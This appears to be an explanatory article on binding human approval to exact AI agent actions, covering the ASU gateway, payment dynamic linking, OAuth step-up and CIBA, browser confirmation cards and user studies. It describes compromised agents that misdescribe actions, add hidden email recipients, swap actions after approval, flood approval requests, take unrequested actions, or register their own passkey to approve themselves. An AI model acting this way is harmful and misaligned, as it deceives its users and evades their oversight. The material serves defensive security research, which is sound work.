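To settle whether Ana agreed to the new administrator, the service would need a record of her approving that change. Neither her session cookie nor a signature from the agent's browser provides one. An action-bound approval, which is valid for one exactly described action, would provide that record and could also replace the elevation window. European law already requires something similar for online payments.

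### What European law requires for payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for how banks and other payment providers verify their customers. Article 5, "Dynamic linking", as worded in the UK's copy, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires that the payer see the amount and payee and that the authentication code work only for those. If Ana gets a code for paying €200 to her landlord, nobody can use it to pay €2,000 or to pay someone else.

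According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution, and the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank can therefore generate the code on its servers and send it to the customer. Linking the code to one payment prevents its use for any other, but an agent that can read the message could still enter the code and approve that payment without the customer.

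Payments are also unusually easy to describe, because the amount and payee cover most of what matters. Before adding an administrator, Ana needs to see the person, the role and the account. Kodathala and colleagues tested a simulated approver and found that 20% of attacks succeeded when it received only the payee and amount of each request, compared with 6% when it received the full details. Those two fields left out details such as an extra recipient on an email.

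### How ASU ties a signature to one action

To test such approvals, Kodathala and colleagues built ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. It uses a gateway, a program on a computer the agent can't reach, which sits between the agent and its tools. The agent can only call tools that the gateway knows, and each tool has a fixed list of arguments. Suppose Ana's company used such a gateway, and the online service offered a tool for adding administrators. At 10:07 the following would happen:

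1. The agent calls the tool with the name Dan Weber, his email address and the company's account.
2. The gateway converts the call into a description in a standard form, $\Delta$, which contains the tool, every argument, Ana's session and an expiry time.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for new administrators, so it stores $\Delta$ and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. Ana opens the gateway's approval page on her phone. It shows a card that the gateway's own code has generated from $\Delta$, with Dan's name, his address and the account.
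5. If she approves with her fingerprint, the passkey on her phone signs a challenge computed from $\Delta$, and the gateway verifies the signature.
6. The agent calls again with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored $\Delta$. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

The gateway computes the challenge with a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short string (a digest) that changes if any part of the text changes. Leaving out a fixed label, the calculation is

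$$h = H(\Delta), \qquad c = H(h, i, n, g).$$

Here $i$ is the reference number, $n$ is a random value used once, and $g$ is the digest of any wider permission that Ana grants at the same time. She signs $c$. If the agent later asks for another administrator, $\Delta$ changes, so $h$ changes too and her signature doesn't match.

Ana asked only for an invoice, so she has a clear reason to refuse an approval card about Dan Weber. If she ignores it, the request expires and nothing changes. Her password entry at 10:00 doesn't affect this, because it doesn't start a period in which the agent can make calls without her approval.

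The card must list every recipient or account in its title, make invisible characters visible, and put the agent's own explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden second recipient. All 15 language models that reviewed the agent's description approved the email, but all 15 refused when they were shown the card, which listed both addresses.

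Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that ASU executes an approved action only once, and only after the person has approved exactly that action. The proof that the person approved exactly that action assumes that the person decides from the card rather than the agent's explanation, that only the person can register the account's first passkey, and that the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed.

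The assumption about passkeys needs particular care on ordinary websites, where users typically register new passkeys in their account settings. If a recent login were enough to register one, an agent in Ana's session might add its own passkey and use it to approve its own requests. To prevent this, the service would have to require approval from an existing passkey before accepting a new one.

### What the tests found

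The approvers in the tests of ASU were language models or simple programs with assumed error rates, not people. The results therefore show how much the approvals depend on their design, but provide little evidence of how often people would catch an attack.

ASU's clearest advantage was against attacks made after approval. In one comparison design, a passkey approval covered the whole session, much as an elevation window does. Attacks that reused such an approval, or substituted another action after the approver had agreed, always succeeded against that design and always failed against ASU. ASU's protection doesn't depend on the approver's attention, because the gateway executes only the stored action.

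The display matters when the agent misdescribes its request from the start. The researchers tested 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted task from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The agent described the user's task while asking permission for the planted one. This worked 54% of the time when approvers saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when they saw ASU's card. That 3% consisted of actions that the policy allowed without asking.

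That result depends on an approver who compares the whole card with the task and never makes a mistake. When the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% of attacks succeeded with ASU, the same as with the agent's own description. Leaving the explanation off the card reduced this to 5%. A service that adopts the design should probably leave the explanation off, since the card already shows everything the action will do.

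Fifteen current language models from nine companies also reviewed 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Some agent products already use a model to review actions, so this is a realistic test of automated approval. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The card showed placeholder text such as "<report placeholder>" in place of an email's contents, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

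An approval card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as one on a phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because ASU lets users approve similar actions in advance. But the experiments never let the agent take over the computer's display, so they couldn't show the main advantage of a phone. The phone's passkey also leaves a signature that the company could check if Ana later disputed the change.

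Letting users approve similar actions in advance can make a careless approval do more harm. One simulated approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them. Attacks that tried to use a permission for a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time without advance approval and 70% of the time when it was offered, because a careless "yes" also covered later requests.

ASU doesn't solve the problem of repeated requests either. It allows one waiting card per session and six calls a minute, and imposes a lockout after three refusals, but floods of requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, down from 100% without these limits.

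### One procedure for local and cloud agents

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, would let the service itself check the person's approval. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs the agent's requests to services. For a sensitive action, this program sends a summary of exactly that action to the person's phone or other device. The person's passkey then signs the digest of a record containing the action, the service's address and a fresh challenge from the service. The service verifies the signature before granting access.

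The approval takes place on the person's own device, so the procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre. That would remove an obstacle for remote browsers, which usually can't reach a passkey on the user's phone. Ana would approve the request on her phone while the agent's browser waited for the result, so the page in the remote browser wouldn't ask for the passkey.

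The design assumes that agents have their own credentials, but an agent using Ana's cookie has none of its own. Ganesan reports no tests and expects that researchers would need user studies to find out whether people review the prompts carefully.

### Sending the request through OAuth

Many services already use OAuth, the standard family of protocols for giving applications access to accounts, and could use it to carry approval requests. RFC 9470, the step-up protocol by Bertocci and Campbell, lets a service refuse a request because the user's login is too old or too weak. The refusal specifies what kind of login the service requires. The application then sends the user to log in again, receives a new access token and repeats the request.

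The step-up protocol is a standard way to signal that a person must act, but the person only proves their identity. The challenge specifies how recent and how strong the login must be, and contains nothing about Dan Weber. The new token can also authorise other requests until it expires, so the protocol by itself recreates the elevation window.

Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask an identity provider to contact the user on another device. South considers it well suited to agents that work for hours or days, because the agent can work on other parts of the task while the user decides. The request can include a short "binding message" describing the action. But the agent's side supplies this message, so a misled agent could request approval to add an administrator and describe the action as an invoice download.

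An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces free text with structured fields, such as the action, the account and the person. Kodathala and colleagues note that Auth0 already offers this combination for agents, with approval of individual actions on a separate device. The resulting token still works for whoever holds it and doesn't carry the user's signature on the details, which come from the application that made the request. A service could accept such a token only once and only for one exact action, but it would have to enforce both limits itself.

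| Method | What the request specifies | What remains unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up challenge | The age and strength of the login | The action |
| CIBA with a binding message | A text from the agent's side | The action, which may not match the text |
| CIBA with structured details | The action and its details | The user's approval, which carries no signature over the details |
| ASU | A digest of the complete action | Nothing in the action, if the approval page is honest |
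| Agent Authenticator | A digest of the action and the service's challenge | Nothing in the action, if the summary is accurate |

### Confirmations in a chat or browser panel

Today's browser agents mostly show confirmation prompts in their own interface. ChatGPT shows them in the chat, Claude in its side panel, and Chrome before some of the forms its agent submits. Such a prompt could stop the change at 10:07, but the service never receives the user's confirmation, so it accepts the request even if no prompt appeared. If the service requires the approval, it doesn't make the change without it.

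The information in these prompts also varies widely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to other services, and Manus in its default setting asked users to allow an action without giving any context. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it examined relied heavily on asking the user. Often the only alternative was a language model that approved actions automatically, and users had little or no control over its decisions.

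Developers who build their own agents don't get much better protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building or connecting agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms for tampering, and in four of them someone could change the action after the person had approved it. They could test seven for flooding, and none limited the number of requests. The audit covered the packages' built-in features, and a careful developer could add the missing checks.

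A browser can do much better without waiting for websites to change. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) describe a browser they built. Just before its agent submits a form, the browser extracts the recipient, amount and destination from the form's actual fields, including hidden ones. It shows them in its own interface, where the page can't alter them, and makes "Deny" the default. Once the user approves, it checks the outgoing request against what they saw.

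Irshad and colleagues tested 13 kinds of attack and 11 legitimate tasks on their own web pages. Without a confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. A confirmation that used the label on the page's button only lowered this to 72%, because a button marked "Save draft" could submit a payment. With the card, no attack succeeded, and the browser completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without a confirmation.

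Here too the approver was a program, which refused every action the card marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the card flagged or stopped every attack in the test, not that a person would have refused each one. The comparison with the button label is more informative, because it shows that asking a person for approval achieves very little if the prompt takes its wording from the page.

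### How often people catch a wrong action

The closest human study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. All participants saw the same accurate, plain descriptions of the actions, including any amount or recipient.

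The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%). One of these was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many probably found helpful. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%. About a third allowed the agent to read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since participants could decide during the day that they wanted travel insurance. The study also involved no real money or accounts. Still, it is a reason for caution about any design that relies on accurate prompts, because participants could see what each action would do and often accepted things they hadn't asked for.

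Asking less often didn't fix this. Another group first set rules to allow, refuse or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan found that they blocked fewer unrequested actions overall than the people who decided every time. Some of the group that set rules joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

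People are worse still at noticing that an agent has deceived them when they are busy with a task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people jobs such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and a dialog that interrupted them when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. The study measured whether people noticed a problem in the agent's work, which is harder than reading an approval request such as "Add Dan Weber as an administrator", but it supports putting an approval in a separate prompt that stops the task.

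Watching the agent work has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some tasks on manipulative websites themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. They avoided unwanted preselected options 80% of the time with the agent, compared with 33% alone, but avoided unnecessary account registration only 25% of the time with the agent, compared with 40% alone. Each figure is based on about eleven people, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain. Participants also tended to focus on the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page.

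Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked an agent's work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and many felt highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and 40% of survey respondents let the agent run with little active monitoring.

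People may also turn approval off if prompts are too frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the software had approved actions automatically, typically because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files.

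With action-bound approvals, Ana would rarely get a prompt, and each one would name a person about to gain control of her company's account. None of these studies tested that situation, but she might pay more attention to such a prompt than to the tenth request of a simulated day. Kodathala and colleagues explored the effect of asking less often by assuming that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. Under that assumption, 35% of attacks got through when the system asked about everything, compared with 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that got through in the second case used actions that no longer triggered a prompt, so asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that could do serious harm.

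### Why the website has to take part

ASU can describe an action precisely because its tools have names and typed arguments, but a browser agent's tools are clicks and keystrokes. If a gateway described the agent's action at 10:07, the card might read "Click 'Save' on this page". That would be accurate, but Ana couldn't tell from it that she was appointing an administrator.

Reading the form, as Irshad and colleagues do, reveals part of what the action would do. Their card would probably show Dan Weber's email address and mark it as high risk, because Ana never mentioned him and a request for an invoice doesn't require submitting a form. But the card has no field for his role. If the form contains `role=3`, only the service defines whether 3 means administrator or read-only guest. The browser detects sensitive steps mainly from forms, submit buttons and a few keyboard shortcuts, so it might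 not ask for approval on a page where moving a switch immediately saves a change.

To make the change, the service's code has to work out which person gets which role in which account. The service could then hold the request, whoever or whatever sent it, show those details on Ana's phone and wait for her passkey. GLPI already saves the request that triggered a password prompt and replays it afterwards. A service that did this without opening a time window for other actions would have one of the main parts of the design.

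The service still needs an accurate description for every guarded action, an approval page or app that the agent can't operate, and a way to replace a lost phone without falling back on an emailed code. If the agent's provider supplied a list of the changes named in Ana's task, as in Hossen's experiment, the service could reject any other change without sending a prompt to her phone.

Article 5 requires payment providers to do this kind of work, but it doesn't cover a change of administrator. A company that sells business software has to decide whether the protection justifies the cost and the extra prompts. It can start with the few actions that give someone else lasting control of an account, because a wrong approval there does the most damage and the prompts are rare enough that people may still read them.
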